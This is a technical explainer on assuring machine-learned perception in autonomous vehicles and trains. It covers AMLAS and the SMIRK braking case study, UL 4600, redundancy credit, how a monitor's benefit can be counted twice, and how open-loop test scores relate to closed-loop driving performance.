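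The same reasoning gives a better requirement for the stop-sign detector. With the half-second delay and deceleration of 4 metres per second squared used earlier to compare the shuttle and the car, a car at 50 km/h needs about 31 metres to stop. It can miss a sign for the first 49 of the 80 metres, or about 105 frames, and still stop in time. A longer run of misses is dangerous, so the requirement should limit how often one occurs. An engineer can't calculate that frequency from a 95% detection rate or a score of 0.90 without knowing how the misses cluster.

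### Putting the model into the vehicle

A model that passes its tests on a developer's computer may perform worse in the vehicle. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's hardware needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights less precisely. At stage 6 the engineers rerun the verification tests on that hardware to check that the detector still meets the three original requirements. They also record their assumptions about the sensors, software and surroundings, and plan how to detect and handle violations during operation.

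Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which the system compensates for the model's errors. A pedestrian detector needs to be right 80% of the time but can't achieve this in every frame, so the system uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, the majority of five frames is right 94% of the time. If the same error persists through all five, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. The benefit therefore again depends on whether errors cluster, which the engineers can only determine from sequences of frames.

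The two versions of AMLAS differ on how much of the vehicle to test at this stage. In the 2021 guidance, engineers test the integrated system against its own safety requirements in operational scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or negotiating a roundabout. They can use simulation, the real hardware or a shadow deployment. Paterson and colleagues (2025) place system-level testing and safety assessment outside the scope of AMLAS and focus on integrating the component. If a supplier says it has "completed AMLAS", a reviewer should ask which version it followed and whether anyone tested the vehicle's behaviour.

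### SMIRK, a complete worked case

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists three published applications of the method: a satellite system that detects wildfires, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and an emergency braking system called SMIRK. SMIRK is the most useful example here. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took a pedestrian detector through all six AMLAS stages, following the 2021 guidance, and published the code, data and full safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

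SMIRK first uses radar to look for objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the detection, mainly with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images like those in its training data. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the object isn't a pedestrian. Simple rules also reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in midair. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

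Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the operating domain small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence and documentation.

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has almost no chance to intervene in ghost braking.

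The team then set six performance requirements for pedestrians on or close to the road. One directly limits clustered misses by requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, the component miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. Not all of the numbers came from the hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues adapted most of the requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector, took the 93% detection rate from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and then checked by experiment that this rate worked for SMIRK. This is reasonable for a demonstrator, but in a real car, the safety argument would lack a link between the acceptable number of accidents and the 93%.

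Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on simulated pedestrians absent from the training data. The table gives their results on four of the requirements, for the detector alone and for the detector with the safety cage's autoencoder.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
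| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified; 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component met the remaining two requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and in system tests the slowest analysis of an image took about 52 milliseconds, roughly half the time available.

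SMIRK needs the safety cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage makes it miss more people. Within 80 metres, the cage's autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23 and raised missed detections from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement. For clustered misses, this is true only under the 3% limit given in their results. The complete component exceeds the 1% limit in their original statement of the requirement.

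A male construction worker accounted for about 92% of the extra misses over all distances, with misses of him rising from 54 to 2,600 when the autoencoder was used. The other figures in the test data were a businesswoman and a child. The development data had included two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The policy for rejected objects could make this worse. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames, so a person whom the cage wrongly rejects can remain undetected for the rest of the approach.

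Model tests can also exaggerate a danger. About half of the detector's false detections within 80 metres were of real children, for whom braking would have been right, but the predicted boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones. Borg and colleagues found this so confusing for newcomers that they recommend training project teams in what a false positive means. They use the term "ghost braking" only for errors by the whole system.

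The test of the whole system used 25 pedestrian scenarios that covered every pair of the main conditions, such as a fast car with a child or a distant pedestrian crossing diagonally. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity and braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking slowed the car from 11 to 3 metres per second before impact.

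Improving the detector could not have prevented these two collisions, because it had already responded in the first possible frame. They resulted from the speeds, the distances and the brakes, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. They also do not violate SMIRK's top-level safety requirement, which is to begin braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A vehicle manufacturer would have to decide separately whether hitting someone at 16 metres per second is acceptable in that situation.

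The team also ran 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and SMIRK never braked for them. It then passed a second set of tests with random variations of up to 10% in every scenario. These results are encouraging, but 50 runs with pedestrians could easily miss a rare failure. If SMIRK failed to brake in one approach in 100, 50 independent runs would still have a 60% chance of showing no such failure.

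The simulator limits the evidence further. A simulated scene contains only what somebody adds, so the detector's training included very few harmless objects to ignore, and plain shapes are a poor substitute for animals, bins and road signs. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues warn that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in another simulator, and they recommend comparing results with controlled real-world tests.

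### What AMLAS leaves to whole-system methods

AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct, and Hawkins and colleagues say that the evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. SMIRK's requirements, for example, cover only upright pedestrians, so the component's safety case could be sound even if the car would hit someone lying on the road.

Paterson and colleagues name two whole-system methods that developers could combine with AMLAS. One is their group's SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which applies to any industry. The other is ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor can't see well enough. Borg and colleagues used a draft of ISO 21448 for SMIRK's hazard analysis and system requirements, and used AMLAS for the evidence about the learned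 component. They found the two compatible.

AMLAS is also intended mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than a driving policy that learns by trial and error. The sepsis system learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and the team that applied AMLAS to it found stages 1 and 2 a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment before they could write a requirement for the model.

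## Entering monitors, fallbacks and redundancy in the argument

AMLAS covers only the component, so another method has to show what a monitor or fallback does for the safety of the whole vehicle. UL 4600, the standard for products that operate without human supervision, does this by requiring a single safety case for the complete product. Other approaches give credit for these safeguards earlier, in a rating or in the requirements for a component. Engineers who combine these approaches can easily count the same safeguard twice.

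### What UL 4600 requires

The product, or "item", can include parts outside the vehicle, such as a cloud-based route planner (UL, 2023). According to Koopman and Widen (2024), the standard defines "safe" as an acceptable level of risk for the whole item after mitigation. A detector therefore has no separate pass mark, and a manufacturer may combine a mediocre detector with strong safeguards if it can show that the risk of the whole item is acceptable.

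Much of the standard is a very long checklist. Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. These are graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to spotting black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that developers need only address the topics that matter for their vehicle. UL also expects design teams to add hazards specific to their product and its operating domain.

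The development team carries out a self-assessment, which is the main technical review. An independent assessor then audits the safety case, mostly for completeness and traceability. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, this assessor may work for the same company as the developers, and the safety case need not be shown to anyone outside the company. Companies that conform to the standard receive no certificate.

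This arrangement has a weakness in how it checks safeguards. If a safety case includes the claim that a monitor stops 99% of dangerous failures, an auditor can confirm that the figure matches a test report. But the team that wrote the argument is mainly responsible for reviewing the technical question of whether 99% is the right number to use at that point. Koopman encourages companies to bring in an outside assessor.

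The third edition, from March 2023, is the latest and added autonomous trucks to the standard's scope. UL (2019) released the December 2019 voting draft free for personal use. The draft is nearly identical to the first edition, so it lacks the second edition's revisions to the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking.

### Learned functions, degraded modes and people

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska applied the standard's section on autonomy to a driverless train. The section has three steps. The developer first identifies the hazards that autonomy creates and chooses mitigations for them, so safeguards are part of the argument from the start. The developer then works out what these mean for the operating domain, and finally goes through the chain from sensing to actuation, explaining how each part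 contributes to the hazards and what reduces the risk.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting draft requires evidence for perception to include at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The draft sets no limit on either rate. Haxthausen and colleagues argue that these two rates would not be enough for a train's obstacle detector, because the distance to the obstacle is also needed.

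Developers of learned perception must also justify the claim that the training data cover the operating domain without bias, and must account for rare but severe events. High average accuracy is not enough if the errors are concentrated in one group. In Haxthausen and colleagues' example, a system that monitors train doors could classify passengers very well overall and still fail systematically for people in wheelchairs.

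According to The Robot Report, the standard's section on dependability covers fault detection and mitigation. The standard also requires developers to describe the operating domain for each mode of operation, including degraded modes. A fallback needs its own description because it often has to work in the same conditions that made the normal system fail.

In an example from UL, a developer excludes snow from the operating domain, but snow may still fall unexpectedly during a journey. The developer must then argue in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane in snow, and give evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the risk from occasional stops to be acceptable. The developer would need a new argument to use the same vehicle and fallback in a snowier city.

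A fallback can also cause harm when it works as designed. Koopman and Widen cite reports of robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in situations they could not handle safely and obstructed emergency crews. Ordinary false alarms can cause collisions too. If a monitor stops a car unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes a collision every 100,000 hours on average. Koopman and Widen report that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the item's total risk. That total should include the collisions the monitor causes.

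The standard does not require any particular technology or architecture, so it sets no fixed reduction for a second sensing channel. The developer must argue how independent the channels are. Haxthausen and colleagues add that full conformance requires the developer to calculate the remaining risk.

UL 4600 excludes from its scope any credit for a driver, safety supervisor or remote operator who performs or supervises the driving. For example, if a vehicle is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over, the developer must show that it does so and that the brake pedal then works. Whether ten seconds is long enough for the driver falls under another standard. AMLAS, by contrast, lets engineers take human help into account in the component's requirements.

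### Where each approach gives credit

The shuttle from the earlier example has a pedestrian detector and a lidar that can stop it independently. An assessor giving a maturity rating could handle the lidar in three ways.

The simplest way to treat a redundant sensor such as the lidar in a component rating is to leave it out, which is why the detector has the same rating in the shuttle and in the car. If the rating gives no credit for the lidar, the vehicle's safety case can at least count the lidar in full.

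Alternatively, managers could require a lower level of the detector because the shuttle also has a lidar, perhaps MLTRL level 6 instead of level 8. This would save work, but there is no fixed relation between levels and failure rates, such as a hundred times fewer missed pedestrians at level 8 than at level 6. The shuttle would also lose evidence about how the detector behaves, including the trials in a production system, and a lidar cannot replace that evidence.

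The third way is to rate the detector, lidar and braking function together as one assembly. This comes closest to what matters on the road, provided the assessor tests the whole assembly rather than giving it the lowest level among its parts. The rating applies only to that assembly. A supplier who sells the detector alone cannot use it, and a manufacturer who replaces the lidar needs to review the rating.

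Under AMLAS, engineers give the credit earlier, when they allocate requirements. If the shuttle may fail to respond to at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and the lidar catches 99% of those the detector misses, the detector may miss one in 1,000. Without the lidar, its limit would be one in 100,000. Engineers return to such assumptions at stage 6. The danger is that people come to treat one in 1,000 as the miss rate of a safe detector, whatever system it is in. If the manufacturer later removes the lidar, the detector still meets its written requirement, which is now a hundred times too lenient.

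Under UL 4600, the developer takes credit for monitors, fallbacks and redundancy at the end, when arguing that the product's remaining risk is acceptable. That argument covers the detector's failures, the lidar's contribution and the harm from unnecessary stops together. This makes it easier to see what depends on what, but the developer needs a figure for each.

ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, gives credit for redundancy through Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). It assigns safety requirements a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Engineers may divide a level D requirement between two elements at levels B and B, or C and A. They may also assign level D to one element and only ordinary quality management to the other. The two elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet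 the original requirement alone.

Under ISO 26262, a learned detector could need no safety level if an independent conventional function met level D. But the standard deals with malfunctions, and a detector that misses a pedestrian because its training data contained nobody in a similar pose has not malfunctioned in that sense. The integrity levels govern how carefully engineers develop each element. They don't measure how many of the pedestrians missed by the detector the conventional function would catch.

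Koopman (2018) recommends a related design for learned functions, the "doer/checker" pair. The doer carries out the normal task and can have a low integrity level. The checker is conventional software with a higher integrity level and is solely responsible for safety. This suits a learned planner, because a simple program can check whether a proposed path keeps a safe distance from every known object. It suits a pedestrian detector less well, because if the checker gets its list of objects from the detector, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the detector missed. The shuttle's lidar avoids this problem because it takes its own measurements.

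ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers more kinds of failure. UL Solutions says it addresses vehicle-level risk from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. Insufficient outputs include cases where an undamaged detector misses a pedestrian. Because the risk is at vehicle level, safeguards outside the AI element can count towards reducing it.

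Aviation calls its version of the doer/checker pair runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, lets a complex function fly the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks whether it is nearing the edge of a safe region. If the aircraft gets too close, a recovery function takes over. A learned controller can then have less assurance than its task would otherwise require, because the safety claim rests on the monitor and recovery function. The approach works best when engineers can define the safe region in measurable terms, such as height and position, and the aircraft has room to recover. A car in a busy street often lacks both room to recover and a safe region that engineers can define this way.

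| Approach | Where the safeguard counts | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity scale, safeguard left out | nowhere in the rating | whether the safety case counts it instead |
| Maturity scale, lower level required | in the target level | what evidence the lower level leaves out |
| Maturity scale, assembly rated | in the combined test results | whether the vehicle has the same assembly |
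| AMLAS | in the requirement for the component | whether the safeguard performs as the engineers assumed |
| UL 4600 | in the remaining risk of the product | whether each reduction appears once, along with the harm the safeguard causes |
| ISO 26262 decomposition | in the rigour required of each element | whether the elements are independent and each is sufficient alone |
| Runtime assurance | in the assurance required of the complex function | whether the monitor acts early enough for recovery |

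### A template for arguing that a monitor works

None of these rules explains how to write the argument itself. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for this, which the safety consultancy Adelard produced for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One covers a learned sensor with a monitor. It has three main claims:

- the sensor has the property that the system needs, such as a certain detection rate
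- the guards, which are the checks inside the monitor, detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region
- the recovery function brings the system back.

Bloomfield and colleagues use a further claim, which they call a side claim, to justify the step from these three claims to the safety of the combination. They say the structure is unremarkable and the important reasoning is in the side claim. All three main claims can be true while the combination is unsafe, for example if a guard detects every problem within half a second but the recovery function needs a full second's notice.

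The template divides guards into three types. An environmental guard checks whether the sensor can handle the current conditions, and it can be as simple as a light sensor that stops a drone from flying in the dark. A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the model. For example, it might alter the input slightly several times to see whether the answer changes. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against known limits.

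Each type of guard has limits. One type checks whether a network's answer changes when the image is slightly altered, but the network may give the same wrong answer every time for an unfamiliar object, so Bloomfield and colleagues do not consider this method suitable for detecting unfamiliar conditions. A behaviour guard will not detect a wrong output that falls within the normal range. Engineers can train some networks to output a confidence value, which a guard could use as a warning of unfamiliar input. But this value is not a probability, and engineers have to test for a suitable threshold again whenever the model changes.

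Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery function because these need more assurance than the sensor they protect. The rule is sensible, but it limits what the guards can do. For example, a light sensor is easy to verify but can't show whether a detector has missed a child.

Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim, which they collected partly in workshops with outside experts. Guards may take too long or react too often, and reacting too often can make the wider system unsafe. The sensor and guard may also share an input, or both have difficulty in the same situations. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the sensor and guard different kinds of data and separate computers. Where some dependence remains, the developer should estimate it and reduce confidence in the claim accordingly.

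Their sample figures show how quickly redundancy can increase the reliability claimed for a system. Five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority 99.1% of the time. Two cameras that each miss 15% of vehicles would together miss about 2%. Both results come from multiplying the individual probabilities, which requires evidence that the sensors fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues think developers will more often be able to show only a limit on the dependence between failures.

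In another sample claim, a guard using satellite positioning reduces false traffic-light detections by 80%. This is a useful improvement, but an assessor should credit a mitigation only against the kind of failure it reduces, so the guard should get no credit against the hazard of running a red light. Rejecting false detections does not recover lights the detector has missed, and an outdated map could cause the guard to reject a real light. The case therefore also needs a claim that the maps are up to date.

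### A freight train with one learned function

Haxthausen and colleagues' train shows how architecture can reduce the amount of machine learning that needs a new kind of safety argument. European railway standards offer no guidance on learned components, and they forbid AI-based software in functions above the lowest safety integrity level. Automatic train protection, which enforces speed limits and stops the train, has the highest of the four levels.

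Their solution is to keep the train protection conventional. A central program, the kernel, makes every decision about braking and changes of mode, and engineers can specify its behaviour completely in advance. Learned components only supply it with information. In the 2022 design, four functions may use learned components: detecting obstacles, reading signals, refining the train's position and watching passengers at the doors. Existing railway standards cover the rest.

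Each of the four functions has two channels, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A voter compares their results. If both channels report an obstacle but at different distances, the voter passes the shorter distance to the kernel. If one channel keeps reporting an obstacle and the other a clear track, the voter signals a failure and the train makes an emergency stop, then continues in a degraded mode. If the train loses a vital function altogether, a remote operator takes control or a driver has to board.

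The voter signals a failure only after the disagreement has lasted for some time, so that the train does not stop for every brief error. Haxthausen and colleagues do not say how long. They limit the design to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, because they know of no reliable obstacle detection at higher speeds. At that speed a train covers 33 metres per second, so a two-second delay would use 67 metres of its stopping distance. Anyone claiming credit for the voter would have to account for this delay.

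In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the idea for freight trains without staff on board. They conclude that only obstacle detection needs evaluation under the newer standards, UL 4600 and ISO 21448. The signalling system already keeps other trains off the track, so the detector only has to find unexpected things such as people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing. However, this conclusion depends on the line, because where trackside equipment does not send signals to the train, their architecture includes a function that reads the signals and may also use a neural network.

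They then calculate how much redundancy the obstacle detector needs. Their design has three modules with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three modules agree. They find that this design would produce fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures an hour, even with cameras as the only sensors. That rate is less than one failure in 1,100 years of continuous operation by a single train, and it meets the target for the second-highest railway integrity level.

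Testing could not measure such a rate directly, so the result depends on the multiplication. Peleska and colleagues require the two channels in each module to reach their answers for different reasons. For example, one might recognise a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. Peleska and colleagues infer that the probability of both channels being wrong is the product of their separate probabilities of error. This inference is questionable, because mud or darkness could hide the wheels and the grille together.

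Haxthausen and colleagues also argue that redundancy lets developers use smaller training and test sets than a neural network working alone would need, because they only have to show that the network has no systematic errors. Railway image collections are much smaller than those for cars, so this would be a great help. But the multiplication that lowers the calculated risk already assumes that neither channel has systematic errors, and a smaller test set provides weaker evidence for that assumption because it is less likely to reveal them.

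### Counting a monitor twice

Double counting is simplest to see with one monitor. Suppose a detector fails hazardously 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours. A monitor and its fallback stop 99% of these failures from becoming accidents, so the rate that remains is

10⁻³ × (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁵ an hour.

Now suppose the supplier measured the detector with the monitor switched on. The test report gives 10⁻⁵, and a separate report on the monitor gives its coverage as 99%. An engineer at the vehicle manufacturer combines them:

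10⁻⁵ × (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁷ an hour.

Both reports are correct, but the result is a hundred times too low, because the 10⁻⁵ already includes the monitor's effect.

Testing before launch would probably not expose the mistake. A vehicle with the true rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 90% chance of driving 10,000 hours without a hazardous failure. The difference becomes obvious only in service. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have such a failure about every ten days, compared with one in nearly three years at the rate claimed in the safety case.

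A reader of SMIRK's published results could easily count the autoencoder's benefit twice. The autoencoder removed 93% of the false detections, leaving them in 0.015% of images. Someone who mistook 0.015% for the detector's own rate and applied the 93% reduction again would get 0.001%. Borg and colleagues avoid this by reporting the rates both before and after the autoencoder.

The same double counting can happen without anyone misreading a test report. A manufacturer might set a limit of 10⁻⁵ hazardous failures an hour for the vehicle and, expecting the monitor to stop 99% of the detector's failures, allow the detector 10⁻³. The supplier meets the 10⁻³ limit and reports that the detector "satisfies the safety requirement derived from the vehicle target of 10⁻⁵". A different team, writing the product's safety case, takes 10⁻⁵ as the detector's failure rate and reduces it by the monitor's 99%.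 The monitor is now credited twice, once in the detector's requirement, as in AMLAS, and again in the argument about the product, as in UL 4600, although each method is sound by itself.

A maturity rating can contribute to the problem too. If assessors rated the detector and monitor as an assembly, the test results behind the rating already include the monitor, but a level 7 looks the same with or without one.

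The remedy is mostly bookkeeping. Every failure rate in a safety case should come with a list of the safeguards that were active during the measurement, and an engineer should apply a monitor's coverage only to a rate measured without its intervention. The safest way to get such a rate is in simulation or on recorded data, since letting a vehicle fail on the road is hardly an option. If the developers measure the rate both ways, they can calculate the coverage directly:

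coverage = 1 − (rate with the monitor) / (rate without it).

In this example, the result is 1 − 10⁻⁵/10⁻³, or 99%. This figure applies only to that detector under those conditions, and another detector may fail in ways the same monitor does not detect.

Sometimes the supplier cannot switch off a plausibility filter built into the detector's software. The manufacturer can still use the measured rate, but must treat the filter as part of the detector and claim no further risk reduction for it. The total must also include any harm the safeguard causes. If the monitor's unnecessary stops lead to one collision in 100,000 hours, as in the earlier example, they add another 10⁻⁵ an hour. The correct total is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, 200 times the figure from the double count.

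## Testing the component in closed loop

The failure rates in a safety case have to come from tests, and a component can do well in one kind of test and badly in another. Most published scores come from open-loop tests, which are quick and give every model identical inputs. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring a detector on logged data took about four minutes, while driving with it along 36 simulated routes took three days. The closed-loop test is worth the extra time only if it exposes failures that the open-loop test misses.

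### How a component with a good score can drive badly

The most basic cause is feedback. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains this for driving policies that learn by imitating a human. Such a policy learns from situations that the human's driving produced, but on the road it has to respond to situations that its own driving produces. If the human always kept near the middle of the lane, the training data contain no examples of getting back from the edge. A small steering error then leads to a slightly unfamiliar camera image, which makes the next error more likely. An open-loop test hides this because the next recorded image shows the view from where the human was, even after the policy makes a mistake.

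A detector's errors affect its later input only through the planner and the brakes. This feedback is probably weaker than it is for a driving policy, which steers the car directly, but a test on recorded data omits it entirely.

Steering errors, like missed stop signs, do more damage when they cluster in time. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, point out that random errors make a car wobble around its path, while a lasting bias to one side makes it crash. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a constant heading error of 1° ends up 87 cm off its path after five seconds. If the error instead switches sides at random every tenth of a second, the typical drift is 12 cm, although the average size of the error is the same.

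Tampuu and colleagues note that a detector trained for average precision gives equal weight to all objects, although nearby moving ones matter most to a driver. A detector that finds 99 of the 100 people in a street has a recall of 99%, even if the person it misses is in front of the car.

Delay is another cause. A detector's output describes the scene at the moment the camera took the picture, and a car at 60 km/h travels more than 8 metres in half a second. Testers normally compare the output with the frame the detector analysed, so delay does not lower the detector's score.

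Finally, the components that receive an acceptable output may misuse it. In the driving software that Schreier and colleagues tested, the tracker estimates an object's speed from how far its box moves between successive time steps. At 20 steps a second, if the box around a parked car shifts by 10 cm in one step, the car appears to move at 2 metres per second, though a 10 cm error hardly affects most detection scores. The software also passes an object to the planner only after the tracker has followed it for four frames in a row. If one miss restarts that count, the planner never receives an object that the detector misses in every fourth frame, even though the detector finds it 75% of the time.

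In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues measured some of these effects separately. They gave a planner the true positions of the objects around the car, added one kind of error at a time, and let the planner drive in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded drives. The table shows the detections' mean average precision (100 is perfect) and the resulting driving score (higher is better).

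| Error added to perfect detections | Mean average precision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0.928 |
| delay of 100 ms | 100 | 0.927 |
| delay of 500 ms | 100 | 0.898 |
| headings of objects wrong by 7.5° | 100 | 0.854 |
| headings of objects wrong by 30° | 100 | 0.718 |
| objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 83.2 | 0.935 |
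| objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far away | 77.3 | 0.925 |
| objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 77.3 | 0.931 |

Delay and wrong headings make the driving worse but leave precision perfect, because this version of the score compares only the centres of objects in the analysed frame. In the two rows for nearby objects, the detections have practically the same precision, but the car drives worse than with perfect perception in one case and slightly better in the other. A real detector's errors vary from object to object, so these exact figures would not apply to it.

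Delay can also change which detector is better. Tanaka and colleagues compared TransFusion-L, which uses lidar, with BEVFusion, which adds cameras and takes longer. BEVFusion had the higher ordinary precision, 68.4 to 64.3. When they allowed for how far objects move during processing, TransFusion-L scored higher, 53.6 to 49.2. Faster software on the same graphics card cut BEVFusion's processing time from 119 to 20 milliseconds and gave it the higher score again, 68.0 to 64.3. A manufacturer choosing between them would need to know how fast each runs on the vehicle's computer, as well as the published scores.

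### Errors that change nothing

Many component errors do not affect how the car drives. A tracker can compensate for a single missed frame, and a planner does not need to know about a car parked behind a wall. In the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues, shifting distant objects lowered precision by 23 points but changed the driving score by no more than 0.003. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, give an example from lane detection. If a detector places the left and right markings too far out by the same distance, the middle of the lane does not move, and a car that follows the middle drives correctly.

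An error can be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in another. The 20-metre boundary was convenient for one planner and one set of recorded drives, but the 60 km/h car from the earlier example needs about 43 metres to stop, so it depends on detections well beyond 20 metres. A 0.6-metre shift is also a mild error compared with missing a pedestrian completely.

Placing objects too near also causes problems, because the car stops earlier than it has to and might not move at all in a narrow street. Still, a purchaser who asks only for higher average precision may pay for better bounding boxes around distant cars without getting a safer vehicle.

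### Forty-five models that steered

Codevilla and colleagues ran an early test of how well open-loop scores predict driving performance. They trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes, so the study tested only steering.

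At several stages of each network's training, the team measured how much its steering differed from the expert's on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips among other cars and pedestrians. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, ignoring the sign. (A correlation of 1 would mean that all the points lay on a straight line.) The team calculated this after discarding the half of the results with the worst open-loop scores. Discarding them tends to lower the correlation, but it reflects the choice developers usually face, which is among their better models.

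Two of the networks had squared errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066 in the new town, but the first completed 9 of its 25 trips and the second completed 14. In a closer comparison of another pair with similar prediction accuracy, one network crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A brief, large error at a turn can cause a crash but has little effect on an average over hours of driving.

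Adding camera views raised the correlation more than changing the error measure did. Replacing squared error with a check of whether the network steered left, right or straight raised it to 0.65. Keeping squared error but including images from two cameras that pointed 30° to either side raised it to 0.77. Those images resemble what a car's camera would record after the car had turned off course, so the test included some of the situations that a steering error creates. A measure that added up errors over successive frames predicted success no better than absolute error, which doesn't fit the theory so well, because that measure should have exposed a lasting bias.

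### Scoring plans instead of steering angles

Open-loop tests have improved since then. NAVSIM, now a common benchmark, gives a model one recorded moment and asks for a plan for the next four seconds. A program then checks the plan against the recorded road and traffic. Its original formula, the PDM Score, is

PDMS = *NC* × *DAC* × (5·*TTC* + 2·*C* + 5·*EP*) / 12.

*NC* measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, and *DAC* measures whether the car stays on the drivable area. The other terms are time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero, even if it is comfortable.

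In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected other researchers' published results for eight driving models tested both on NAVSIM and in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, with traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

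They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 8 for the eight models, so *ρ* is 0.90. NAVSIM and Bench2Drive disagree about the order of only three of the 28 possible pairs.

All three disagreements involve models near the top. DriveSuprim had the highest NAVSIM score, but SparseDriveV2 drove better in closed loop. SafeDrive was third on NAVSIM but fell behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to over-cautious driving, which they say led to penalties for slowness. This is doubtful because SafeDrive had a higher progress score than both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, and by their description, the version of the driving score used in this comparison omits the penalty for slow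 driving. Chance may explain part of the drop, since SafeDrive trailed Hydra-NeXt by 7 points and they put the variation between repeated runs of one model at about 5.

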